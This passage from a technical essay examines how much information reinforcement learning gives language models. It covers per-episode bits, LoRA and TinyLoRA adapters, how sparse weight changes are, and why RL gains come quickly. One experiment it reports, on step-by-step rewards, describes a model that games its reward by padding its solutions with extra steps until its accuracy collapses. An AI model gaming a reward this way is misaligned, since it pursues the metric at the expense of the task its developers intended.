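At low pass rates the updates are also erratic. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no successes, a 37% chance of containing one and a 26% chance of containing more. One batch may give the model nothing to imitate, and the next may push it hard towards a single attempt. At a pass rate of 50%, the number of successes in a batch of the same size typically varies by only about 3%.

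Practical algorithms compare attempts within small groups. If each attempt passes with probability p, all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K, as in the formula for pass@k. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) gives this probability as 18.5% at a pass rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20% and 0.33% at 30%. The same formula gives 85% at a pass rate of 1%. Under GRPO, a group in which every attempt fails has no effect on the weights, and this can happen well into training. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studies models that had too much supervised fine-tuning before RL, reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point.

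At a pass rate of 10%, a group of sixteen attempts that all fail has a surprisal of 2.4 bits, but GRPO does not use this information.

At a pass rate of 1%, 93% of the groups of 16 attempts that contain any success contain exactly one. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) proves that the part of the update that comes from successes then depends on a single attempt, so its peculiarities are not averaged out. If that attempt contains an arithmetic error and a later error that happens to cancel it, training reinforces both.

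The expected spread of rewards within a group of g attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

where σ² is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For 16 attempts it is 0.234 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0093 at 1%, about 25 times less. *Prompt replay* (2026) links this quantity to the speed of learning. To a first approximation, the improvement that one training step can bring has an upper bound proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at a pass rate of 50%. The method in that paper therefore reuses problems of medium difficulty. Entropy and variance are different measures, but both peak at 50% and fall to zero at the two ends.

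### Several attempts at one problem

In GRPO, the model makes K attempts at each problem. Thinking Machines counts one bit per attempt, so 32 attempts give up to 32 bits. In another calculation, the total grows only with the logarithm of K, which would give 5 bits for the same 32 attempts. Both can be right because they describe different tasks.

Take a maths problem whose answer is one number, and suppose that 16 attempts end in 16 different numbers. At most one of them is right. The verdicts can therefore form only 17 patterns: one for each attempt that might be the sole success, and one in which all fail. Identifying one pattern among 17 takes at most log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits. Attempts that end in the same number pass or fail together, which reduces the total again. If the 16 attempts contain only three distinct answers, there are four patterns and at most 2 bits. In general the limit is

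$$\log_2(M+1) \;\le\; \log_2(K+1)$$

where M is the number of distinct answers among the K attempts. Doubling the number of attempts then raises the limit by less than one bit.

In programming tasks, by contrast, any combination of 16 different programs may pass the tests, which allows 2¹⁶ patterns and up to 16 bits. For K attempts with a pass rate of p, the limit is K × H(p), where H is the binary entropy, or about 13 bits for 16 attempts at a pass rate of 25%. The actual amount is lower because programs that use the same approach tend to have the same bugs.

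Both limits follow from the one-bit proof if we replace the single verdict R with the verdicts on the whole group. They differ only in how many patterns of verdicts the task allows. Extra attempts at a maths problem add few bits about the answer, but they are still useful because averaging over several correct solutions reduces the noise in the gradient.

### An experiment with a hidden number

The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a direct test of the bit count on a very small problem. A small neural network had to memorise one random whole number between 1 and N. In the supervised version, training showed it the number. In the RL version, the network guessed and received a single reward at the end of the episode, which was zero unless the guess was exactly right. The experimenter repeated each condition with ten random starting points.

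| Possible numbers (N) | Bits needed to identify one | Episodes, supervised | Episodes, RL | Bits per blind guess, H(1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 19 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 129 | 0.081 |
| 500 | 9.0 | 2 | 599 | 0.021 |

Supervised learning took two episodes at every size, while the number of RL episodes grew roughly as N to the power 0.89. The network seems to have done no better than random search, since guessing at random, with repeats, takes N tries on average and the network needed more than that at all three sizes. The experimenter took the exponent below 1 as a sign that the network did slightly better than random search, but the exponent is below 1 because the excess over N was proportionally larger when N was 10.

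The results also show why "one bit per episode" is too high as a prediction. A learner that got a full bit from each episode would need seven episodes to identify one of 100 numbers, but the network needed 129. The entropy of the verdict gives a much closer estimate. Each episode could test only one number, so a blind guess among the 100 supplies just 0.081 bits. At that rate, 129 guesses supply about 10 bits, compared with the 6.6 that the task requires.

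The test provides little direct evidence about language models. The network had one fact to memorise and no prior knowledge to make some guesses more likely than others. Such knowledge is the main thing a pretrained model brings to RL. The experimenter also tried the task on a language model with a billion weights, but only 3 of 120 runs succeeded, none of them with supervised learning. The post attributes the failures to the settings, such as a learning rate that was too low. A third version of the small experiment rewarded guesses for being close, and did far worse than the pass-or-fail version.

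### Limits of the count

Ord states that these figures are upper limits on the information training offers a model. A model may learn less than this, so it won't necessarily learn more from a method with a higher limit.

In pretraining, some of the 3 bits contain nothing useful for the model to learn. After "The parcel was addressed to Mrs", the next token is a surname that no amount of training could predict, but the algorithm still adjusts the weights towards the name the writer used. As a model improves, unpredictable tokens like this make up a growing share of the remaining surprisal, so more of each gradient is noise. Web text is also repetitive, and the fiftieth copy of a licence agreement adds almost nothing.

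Ord argues that the gap is too wide for such losses to close. Pretraining would teach less per token than the one-bit ceiling of a million-token RL episode only if the model learned less than one bit from every million tokens. GPT-4 would then have learned less than one bit for every 100,000 weights. Since networks can store at least one bit per weight, almost all of its capacity would be unused. The argument is convincing for the quantity of information, at least for episodes of that length.

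The bit count is based on surprisal, which, as Ord concedes, doesn't measure usefulness. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the count but argues that RL's few bits all concern the goal. Developers can also raise the number of bits an episode can deliver by giving partial credit. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Even at 32 bits per million tokens, pretraining would still offer more than 90,000 times as many.

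Finally, a count of bits can't be converted into benchmark scores. Wang and colleagues updated Qwen 3.8 only 48 times, on roughly 25,000 attempts, and its pass rate at building repositories rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. The maximum information those attempts could carry is equally consistent with a gain of half a point or twenty points.

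## How much do a model's weights need to change in reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had about 5.3 million episodes. At a limit of one bit per episode, its pass-or-fail verdicts carried at most 5.3 million bits, while the model has 671 billion weights. Whatever the model learned from those verdicts should therefore fit in a much smaller set of numbers. Some researchers have tested this prediction by restricting what RL may change, and others by comparing a model's weights before and after ordinary RL.

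### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

γ is a constant. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, A has r rows of 4,096 numbers and B has r columns of 4,096, where r is the rank. At rank 1, the adapter measures how strongly the input matches the pattern in A and adds the pattern in B to the output, scaled by the strength of that match. Each further rank adds another pair of patterns. A rank-1 adapter trains 8,192 numbers, which determine the changes to all 16.8 million entries of W.

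Thinking Machines compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was about ten times higher for LoRA. The researchers tried a range of learning rates in every condition because a single shared rate would have put one method at a disadvantage.

In supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning for a while and then fell behind. Higher-rank adapters fell behind later, as one would expect if an adapter runs out of capacity.

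In RL, the rank of LoRA made almost no difference. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), with a reward only for the right answer. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining had included data that improves its maths, which would make it harder to tell what RL itself taught. LoRA at rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. In a larger experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and harder collection. The learning curves were almost identical at every rank, and so were the results on AIME problems outside the training set. With or without LoRA, the models learned to write longer solutions in which they backtracked and checked their work.

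Estimates of how much information the training provides fit these results. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A tighter limit is about 50,000 bits, because 32 attempts at a problem with one right answer provide at most 5 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has 3 million parameters and could store about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. R1-Zero's 5.3 million bits would also fit in a low-rank adapter, and Thinking Machines predicts that one could reproduce the R1-Zero results, though it did not run that experiment.

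Whether adapters match full fine-tuning depends on where they go. When Thinking Machines put them only on the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the models learned less, even with the same number of trained parameters. The models' other large matrices hold most of the weights and need adapters too.

LoRA also saves compute by skipping about half of the backward pass. This cuts the FLOP per token by about a quarter in RL, where the model also has to generate each token. Using a small adapter doesn't reduce the number of attempts the model has to make.

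### Tasks on which rank 1 falls behind

Other experiments, with less careful tuning, have found that rank matters in RL. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, the blogger kalomaze trained Qwen models on three tasks. Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning on an easy task, sorting names alphabetically over several turns of conversation. The second task was putting shuffled sentences back in order, with a reward only for a perfect result. Ranks 1 and 4 lagged well behind ranks 16 and 64 on this task over 100 steps. The gaps between neighbouring ranks were wider on the third task, long maths problems.

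These runs all used the same scaling rule, with no search for the best learning rate at each rank, which may explain part of the difference. The low-rank curves were also still rising when training stopped, and kalomaze suspects that a small adapter may just need longer to reach the same performance.

Large adapters can also fail. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on hard DeepMath problems, using adapter ranks from 1 to 256. Performance was fairly stable at low ranks, declined at 64 and collapsed at 128 and above. The collapsed adapters used only a small fraction of their available directions. The experiment used one random seed and one training recipe, so it doesn't show that high ranks fail in general. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse after tuning the learning rate.

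### Thirteen numbers

Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has 3 million parameters, many more than the bit count requires. Morris and colleagues developed TinyLoRA to find out how few parameters an adapter needs.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-1 patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest patterns in each of the model's own matrices and freezes them. What remains is a 2 × 2 table that says how to remix the two patterns, and TinyLoRA doesn't train even those four entries freely. It builds the table by adding up fixed random tables, and trains only how much of each to use:

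$$W' = W + U S \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big) V^\top$$

U, S and V hold the frozen patterns and their strengths, each P_i is a fixed random 2 × 2 table, and v₁ to v_u are the trained numbers. All the matrices in the model can share the same v. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), which reimplements the method, counts 196 adapted matrices in the Qwen2.5 models. If they share v, 13 trained numbers determine all 784 entries in the combined tables, one 2 × 2 table per matrix, and these entries determine the change to every weight in the 196 matrices.

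Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by both RL and supervised fine-tuning, and report the best learning rate at each size, averaged over three seeds:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Capacity alone can't explain why it did worse than reinforcement learning with 13, because both methods were adjusting the same 13 parameters, so supervised fine-tuning could also have found the values that score 91%. It settled on different values because its loss rewards reproducing the worked solutions word for word, including details that don't affect the answer.

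The researchers then trained on 8,523 harder problems and averaged the scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Trained parameters | Average score | Share of the gain from full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 40.3% | – |
| | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| | 100,352 | 54.6% | 96% |
| | All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 32.7% | – |
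| | 16 | 37.1% | 29% |
| | 504 | 46.1% | 88% |
| | All 3.1 billion | 48.0% | 100% |

The 7B model's GSM8K accuracy before training is 76% in the first experiment and 88.2% in the second, so thirteen parameters add 15 points over the first baseline and 3.6 over the second. Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully fine-tuned scores in the second experiment from another team's paper, and they don't discuss the gap. A different prompt or way of extracting answers could account for it, in which case some of the 15 points may reflect learning to present answers in the expected form. The shares in the last column also compare scores from two different set-ups, so they are approximate. One of the six benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

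### What fits in 26 bytes

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Anyone who has the original model and the random tables can rebuild the trained model from those 208 bits, so training can't have added more information than that. Training made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, for a total of 90,000 attempts. That is more than 400 attempts for every bit in the result, so finding even this tiny update took considerable compute.

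The 208 bits are enough only because the pretrained model supplies nearly everything else. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve these problems and only its style had to change, for example to longer answers, which are known to improve maths scores.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their full gain. Llama 3 models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would leave less for RL to add. All of these experiments were on maths.

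Steering vectors show what such a small change can do. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal state at one layer, whatever the input. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that models with steering vectors trained by RL match fully RL-trained models on standard maths benchmarks, and takes this as evidence that RL amplifies skills the model already has. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) examined such vectors one layer at a time. The vector in the last layer mainly affected the first token of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Starting with "Step" leads the model to write a worked solution, so changing one token can affect hundreds that follow. The vector in the next-to-last layer favoured words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text.

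A small update also has a formal advantage. A model chosen from a limited number of candidates has little room to memorise the quirks of its training problems. The simplest bound of this kind limits how far the average pass rate on new problems can fall below that on the training problems:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where b is the size of the update in bits, n the number of training problems and δ the accepted chance of error. With 208 bits, 7,500 problems and a 5% chance of error, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. With 100,352 parameters the formula allows a gap of more than 800 points, which is no guarantee at all. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA in this way, with a more refined kind of bound. The guarantee assumes that the original model had not already seen the training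 problems, which is uncertain for Qwen.

### How many weights ordinary RL changes

Full fine-tuning can change any of a model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after RL and found that only about 5 to 30% of the weights had changed, across seven algorithms and ten models. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights did not change. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of weights unchanged.

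The changes were spread across nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated one RL run but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, the new model scored 72.2% on 500 MATH problems, against 69.8% for the original run. They concluded that RL changes a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) reports almost the same figures for the same algorithms and many of the same models, so it adds little independent support.

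Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store and run models in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps about eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart near 0.01, so rounding removes any change smaller than half that gap. RL often uses a learning rate of around one millionth, and the usual optimiser moves each weight by roughly that much per step. A weight near 0.01 would therefore have to move in the same direction for about 30 steps before its stored value changed. Values near 0.0001 are more than a hundred times closer together, so a single step can change the stored value of a weight that small.

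Training software keeps a second copy of the weights in 32-bit precision, where small changes add up. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared this copy with the 16-bit one during five kinds of RL on a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Each update changed more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights but only 0.6 to 0.7% of the 16-bit weights. In a coarser 8-bit format, only 0.07% changed. They wanted to reduce network traffic, because RL systems repeatedly copy the new weights from the chips that train the model to the chips that generate attempts. Sending only the weights that changed in the lower-precision format cuts the data by a factor of up to about 100.

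The share of weights reported as unchanged also depends on how changes are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored changes smaller than 0.00001, a threshold that is negligible for a large weight but is 10% of a weight of 0.0001. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted every change in the stored 16-bit value and found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after RL. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used Mukherjee and colleagues' threshold. It reports 77% of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B, while *The Path Not Taken* reports 54% for the same model.

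| Measurement | Period | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, 16-bit, ignoring changes under 0.00001 | Whole run | 4 to 32% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 16-bit, every stored change | Whole run | 8 to 64% |
| Hu and colleagues, 16-bit | One update | 0.6 to 0.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, 32-bit | One update | 99.4 to 99.7% |

The figure of about 1% therefore applies to a single update. Visible changes accumulate over a run, and Wu and colleagues found that the share of unchanged weights fell steadily during training.

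To test the rounding explanation, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to survive, and the apparent sparsity largely disappeared. But rounding can't be the whole explanation, because a weight that RL kept pushing in one direction would eventually show a change. They argue that most changes also stay small because RL trains on the model's own attempts, so each step moves its behaviour only slightly. In addition, they argue, the structure that pretraining left in the weights steers changes away from the most influential ones.

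In one experiment, researchers rearranged the weights in two layers of a Qwen3 model without changing its output. Separate RL runs still tended to change the same positions in the other layers, but in the two rearranged layers the overlap fell to the level of chance. Which positions change thus depends more on the pretrained model than on the task.

*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which RL left 77.2% of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged, compared with 8.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Of the changes RL made, 73% were to the smallest 30% of the weights, where the rounding steps are finest.

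Given these results, the weights that RL changes probably don't form a small circuit that stores what the model has learned. Separate runs tend to change the same weights, but change them differently. Wu and colleagues found that the updates of two RL models trained from the same starting point were nearly orthogonal, so knowing the direction of one barely helps predict the direction of the other. Averaging the weights of two RL-trained models lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while averaging two models trained by supervised fine-tuning raised it.

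Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates also have a high rank, more than 99% of the maximum possible, although Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with rank 1. The two findings are compatible because rank counts every direction in which a matrix has changed, however slightly. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in thousands of directions, but one per matrix may be enough.

The number of changed weights doesn't measure how much the rewards taught the model. In R1-Zero, about 94 billion of the 671 billion weights (14%) changed, or about 18,000 for every episode. A naive list of which weights changed would take about 390 billion bits, over 70,000 times as many as the rewards could supply. Nearly all the detail in the update must come from other sources, such as the original weights and the tokens the model sampled in its attempts.

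### Does a denser reward need a higher rank?

If the thin signal is the reason that rank 1 is enough, a richer signal should at some point require a higher rank. *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Gernitis, tested this by training the small Qwen3-1.7B model on MATH problems with the same algorithm and three kinds of reward. The first reward judged only the final answer. The second came from a model that scored each step of the reasoning. The third and densest, on-policy distillation, scored every token by comparing the prediction of the model being trained with that of a larger model. Each reward had three runs at each of five ranks and three with full fine-tuning, for 54 runs in total. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

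| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| Each reasoning step (at its peak) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Each token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Denser rewards did not require a higher adapter rank. With the step-by-step reward, the model learned to earn more reward by writing more steps, until it ran out of tokens before giving an answer and its accuracy fell to zero. Gernitis concludes that training dynamics, not the information in the reward, determine how large an adapter must be.

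The experiment was too small to support this conclusion. Each run had 100 steps of 16 attempts, so the final-answer reward supplied at most 1,600 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about a million parameters, which can store roughly two million bits. The 1,600 attempts had at most 1,536 tokens each, or 2.5 million tokens in total, so even at one bit per token the densest reward would barely have filled the smallest adapter. The theory therefore also predicts that rank 1 would suffice in all three cases. The test set had only 100 problems, so each score was uncertain by about 5 points, and small effects of rank would not have been visible either.

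Shen and colleagues provide better evidence that a dense signal need not require a large update. They restricted training to 16 directions per weight matrix, chosen early in the run. On-policy distillation performed as well as it did without the restriction, while supervised fine-tuning became much worse. Both methods give feedback on every token, but in distillation the model trains on its own attempts, which are already close to its current behaviour. The size of the update therefore depends on how far a method moves the model from that behaviour, as well as on how many bits of feedback the model receives.

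### Was little learned?

The small updates show that RL added little information in these experiments. For TinyLoRA on GSM8K, the strict limit is 208 bits. Those 208 bits still raised the model's accuracy by as much as 15 points, because they selected a better way of using what it had learned in pretraining. Before RL, the model in Gernitis's experiment solved 30% of problems in one attempt and 54% within four. After RL with the final-answer reward, it solved about 54% in a single attempt. The test conditions differed somewhat, but the figures suggest that RL mostly made existing successes reliable, which is a large improvement for a user.

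The small updates also don't confirm that RL can provide only a little information. Rank 1 would be enough if RL could provide only a few bits, but also if the task needed only a few, however many RL could provide. Nearly all the experiments used maths problems that the model could sometimes solve before RL, where both explanations make the same prediction. Separating them would take a task that requires knowledge the model lacks, or a run with enough episodes to provide more information than the adapter can store. With pass-or-fail rewards, Gernitis's rank-1 adapter would have needed more than a thousand times as many attempts to reach that limit.

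## If the signal is so thin, why does reinforcement learning improve models so fast?

DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which supplied about 44 trillion bits at about 3 bits each. The verdicts in the R1-Zero reinforcement learning run that followed added at most 5.3 million bits, or one for every 8 million from pretraining. Yet the pass rate on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during that run.

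The argument about information is that an episode with a pass-or-fail reward delivers at most one bit, so RL must improve a model slowly for the compute it uses. Most critics accept the one-bit limit, which has a short proof. They dispute that slow improvement follows from it, some more successfully than others.

### Bits and capability

The R1-Zero figures refute the simplest form of the inference, which treats every bit as equally useful. Learning the 20-bit combination of a safe with a million settings helps you open it far more than learning 20 bits about the scratches on its door. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord grants that his argument may therefore be much weaker than it first seems.

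If bits don't measure capability, the small number of bits in RL's signal doesn't prove that its returns on compute are poor, but fast gains don't prove that they are good either. Some of R1-Zero's gain came from learning to write longer answers, which take more compute every time someone uses the model. Determining the returns requires measuring performance against compute directly.

### Which bits concern the task

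In September 2026 Patel asked three researchers why RL works so well in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese-language summary of the episode, reports the answer of Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra. Millidge's explanation is that supervised fine-tuning makes a model match every token of the reasoning in its training data, and most of those tokens have little to do with getting the answer right. RL trains the model only on whether its answer was right, so noise doesn't obscure the useful signal.

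Patel had made a similar concession in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay on bits per sample. Pretraining teaches a model what internet text looks like, which is only indirectly related to doing useful work. Even text that explains how to do a task rarely records the thinking of someone who makes a mistake, notices it and recovers.

Over 10,000 tokens, pretraining offers about 30,000 bits and an RL episode at most one, so RL offers more relevant information only if fewer than one in 30,000 of the pretraining bits bear on the task. For a million-token episode, the threshold is one in 3 million. A narrow skill such as competition mathematics might meet the first condition, since very little web text is about it, but a broad one such as writing clear English wouldn't come close. The difference in relevance can therefore explain fast progress on chosen tasks, but it gives no reason to expect RL to match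 pretraining across everything a model can do.

The noise in worked examples is also something developers can reduce without RL. Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, score each token of a demonstration by how much the task itself helps to predict it. They run the original model twice, with and without the problem in view, and compare the probabilities it gives to the token:

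$$c_t = \frac{\log p_t - \log p_t^-}{-\log p_t^-}$$

Here p_t is the probability with the problem in view and p_t⁻ is the probability without it. The method limits the score to between 0 and 1, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose a number in a solution has a probability of 1% without the problem and 50% with it. Its surprisal falls from 6.6 bits to 1 bit, which gives a score of 0.85. A linking phrase that is 90% likely either way scores zero, so the model doesn't learn from it.

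Fine-tuning with these scores did better than standard supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and programming, using the same demonstrations and no attempts by the model. This supports Millidge's premise that many of the bits in a worked solution don't help with the task, but weakens the conclusion that only a reward can separate them from the useful ones.

### Do the gains really come in a few steps?

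RL often produces large gains within tens or hundreds of training steps, far fewer than pretraining needs for similar improvement. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and raised its average score on three maths benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.3%. A related method they tested made most of its progress in about the first 100 steps.

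But a single step can include many attempts. Each of their steps used four attempts at each of 1,024 problems, so 100 steps made about 410,000 attempts. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt, that is up to 1.7 billion tokens, and the verdicts on them carry at most 410,000 bits. This is a modest amount of information compared with what a rank-1 adapter can hold, but far more than "100 steps" suggests.

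Part of a fast early gain can also come from the model learning to finish its attempts and state an answer. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model on puzzles about sets of whole numbers, such as filtering a range and finding the median of what is left. In one control run, the reward was 1 for any attempt that stated a final answer, right or wrong. The pass rate on new problems rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, compared with 70 to 77% in the runs that rewarded correct answers. Learning to finish and state an answer could therefore account for half to two-thirds of the improvement in those runs.

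That control had only one run, and its benefit disappeared under greedy decoding, where the model always chooses its most likely token. In that setting, the format reward lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7%, while the reward for correct answers raised it to 78.7% on the same problems. A model that starts out presenting its answers badly can gain a lot from very few bits, and a benchmark score doesn't distinguish this from better reasoning.

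### Training on the model's own successes

Critics of the bit count also often point out that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts tends to do worse than RL, even though it gives feedback on every token. If a signal on every token were so valuable, they reason, this fine-tuning should easily beat RL.

Chaudhry's main experiment compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same sets of at most 100 problems, with hypotheses registered before training. GRPO made 19,200 attempts over 300 steps, sampling from the current model at each step. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning sampled its attempts from the original model all at once, kept the correct ones and trained on them repeatedly. GRPO scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher, even though Chaudhry ran a 27-run search for the best fine-tuning settings and none for GRPO. Fine-tuning hardly improved greedy accuracy.

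The fine-tuned models may have done worse than GRPO partly because few of their examples came from hard problems, where GRPO made most of its gain. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct attempts. When Chaudhry fine-tuned in three rounds instead of one, collecting new attempts from the improved model between rounds, the fine-tuning recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap. That gain is close to the 2.3 points by which the same model's score could vary between machines.

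Xiong and colleagues nearly matched GRPO with a method called RAFT++, which also trains only on correct attempts. It collects new attempts at every step, from a pool of about 860,000 problems, and corrects for changes in the model between collecting an attempt and training on it. RAFT++ averaged 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO. With a smaller Llama model, the scores were 27.6% and 28.4%. RAFT++ learned faster at first, but it slowed as its attempts became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. The researchers think training on failures helps by keeping the model's attempts varied.

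*Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports that in every language tested, accuracy rose from the base model to supervised fine-tuning, then to fine-tuning on correct attempts, then to RL. This supports the critics less than it seems to, because the correct attempts came from a model that had already been through RL and so carried some of what RL had taught it. The comparison can't show how well a model learns from correct attempts it produced itself without RL.

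Training a model on its own correct attempts has the same ceiling as RL, one bit per attempt, because the model's own tokens contain no information about the hidden answer. The critics also miscounted the bits when they predicted that this method would beat RL. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the policy gradient is next-token training on newly sampled correct attempts, which is why RAFT++ and GRPO get such similar results.

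Worked solutions from outside the model, by contrast, contain information that the model lacks. They are the right comparison for Millidge's point about noise, and the evidence for it is better here. In the TinyLoRA experiments, RL beat fine-tuning on reference solutions even when both could adjust only 13 parameters.

### How noise cancels

Morris and colleagues attribute that result to what they call signal separation. RL samples new attempts on every pass through the data, so the effects of useful features accumulate while those of accidental ones cancel out. In supervised fine-tuning, the model typically sees the same solution to each problem on every pass, so nothing separates the useful features from the accidental ones.

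Suppose that half of a model's attempts include a check of the result, and that 60% of those succeed, against 40% of the others. Half of the attempts also open with "First", which has no effect on success. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate of those with a check is about 10 percentage points above the overall rate. The success rate of those that open with "First" typically differs from the overall rate by about 1.6 points, through luck. Training therefore strengthens the habit of checking about six times as much as the opening word. With only 16 attempts, the typical difference due to luck is about 12.5 points, so training may strengthen the opening word more than the checking.

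So the separation works, but it needs many attempts because noise shrinks only with the square root of their number. The argument explains why RL makes better use of a small update than supervised fine-tuning does. It doesn't show that finding the update takes little compute, so it doesn't refute the compute argument.

In Chaudhry's random-reward control, the algorithm gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%, so training on 9.3 million tokens of attempts made the model worse when the rewards carried no information about correctness.

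### A short distance to travel

A pretrained model may need very few bits to acquire a skill, because it can already do most of what the skill requires. If a model knows 1,000 strategies for a type of problem, one of which works reliably, picking out that strategy takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Learning a language takes far more information. Suppose a learner already has 20,000 concepts and only has to match each one to one of 20,000 foreign words. There are 20,000 × 19,999 × … × 1 ways to pair them, so identifying the right pairing takes about 257,000 bits, not counting grammar or pronunciation. A learner who could only guess one pair at a time and be told "right" or "wrong" would need about 100 million guesses.

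A model that picks all 1,000 strategies equally often will need about 1,000 attempts to find the one that works, even though the choice takes only 10 bits. If pretraining has already raised the chance of picking that strategy to 10%, the choice takes only 3.3 bits and about 10 attempts. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of bits the model still needs and makes each attempt more informative.

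Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said on Patel's podcast that RL can raise a model's pass rate on a task from 0.5% to 90% in something like a sudden phase change. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 bits of selection. Averaged over dozens of tasks that improve at different times, such jumps look like steady progress.

Developers deliberately reduce how far RL has to move a model. In mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, they train the model to predict the next token in large amounts of synthetic reasoning. According to Zhang, Millidge estimates that this brings the model about 80% of the way to its state after RL.

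The starting-point argument is the best explanation of how a thin signal can produce fast gains, and it is consistent with the bit count. It also limits what the fast gains prove. RL looks efficient because the model learned nearly everything it does in pretraining and mid-training, and a comparison that counts only RL's own compute leaves out the compute used in those stages. If none of the strategies the model already has work, RL's few bits of signal can't select a good one.

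### A task that prediction doesn't solve

Tsilivis and colleagues studied a case in which next-token prediction fails and RL then succeeds almost at once. The task is parity: given a row of bits, the model has to output whether the number of 1s is odd. This is extremely hard for a neural network to learn in one step, because changing any single bit reverses the answer. Researchers believe the number of examples required grows exponentially with the row's length. But parity is easy to learn one bit at a time, by keeping a running parity (1 for odd, 0 for even). For the row 1 0 1 1 0, the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the last is the answer.

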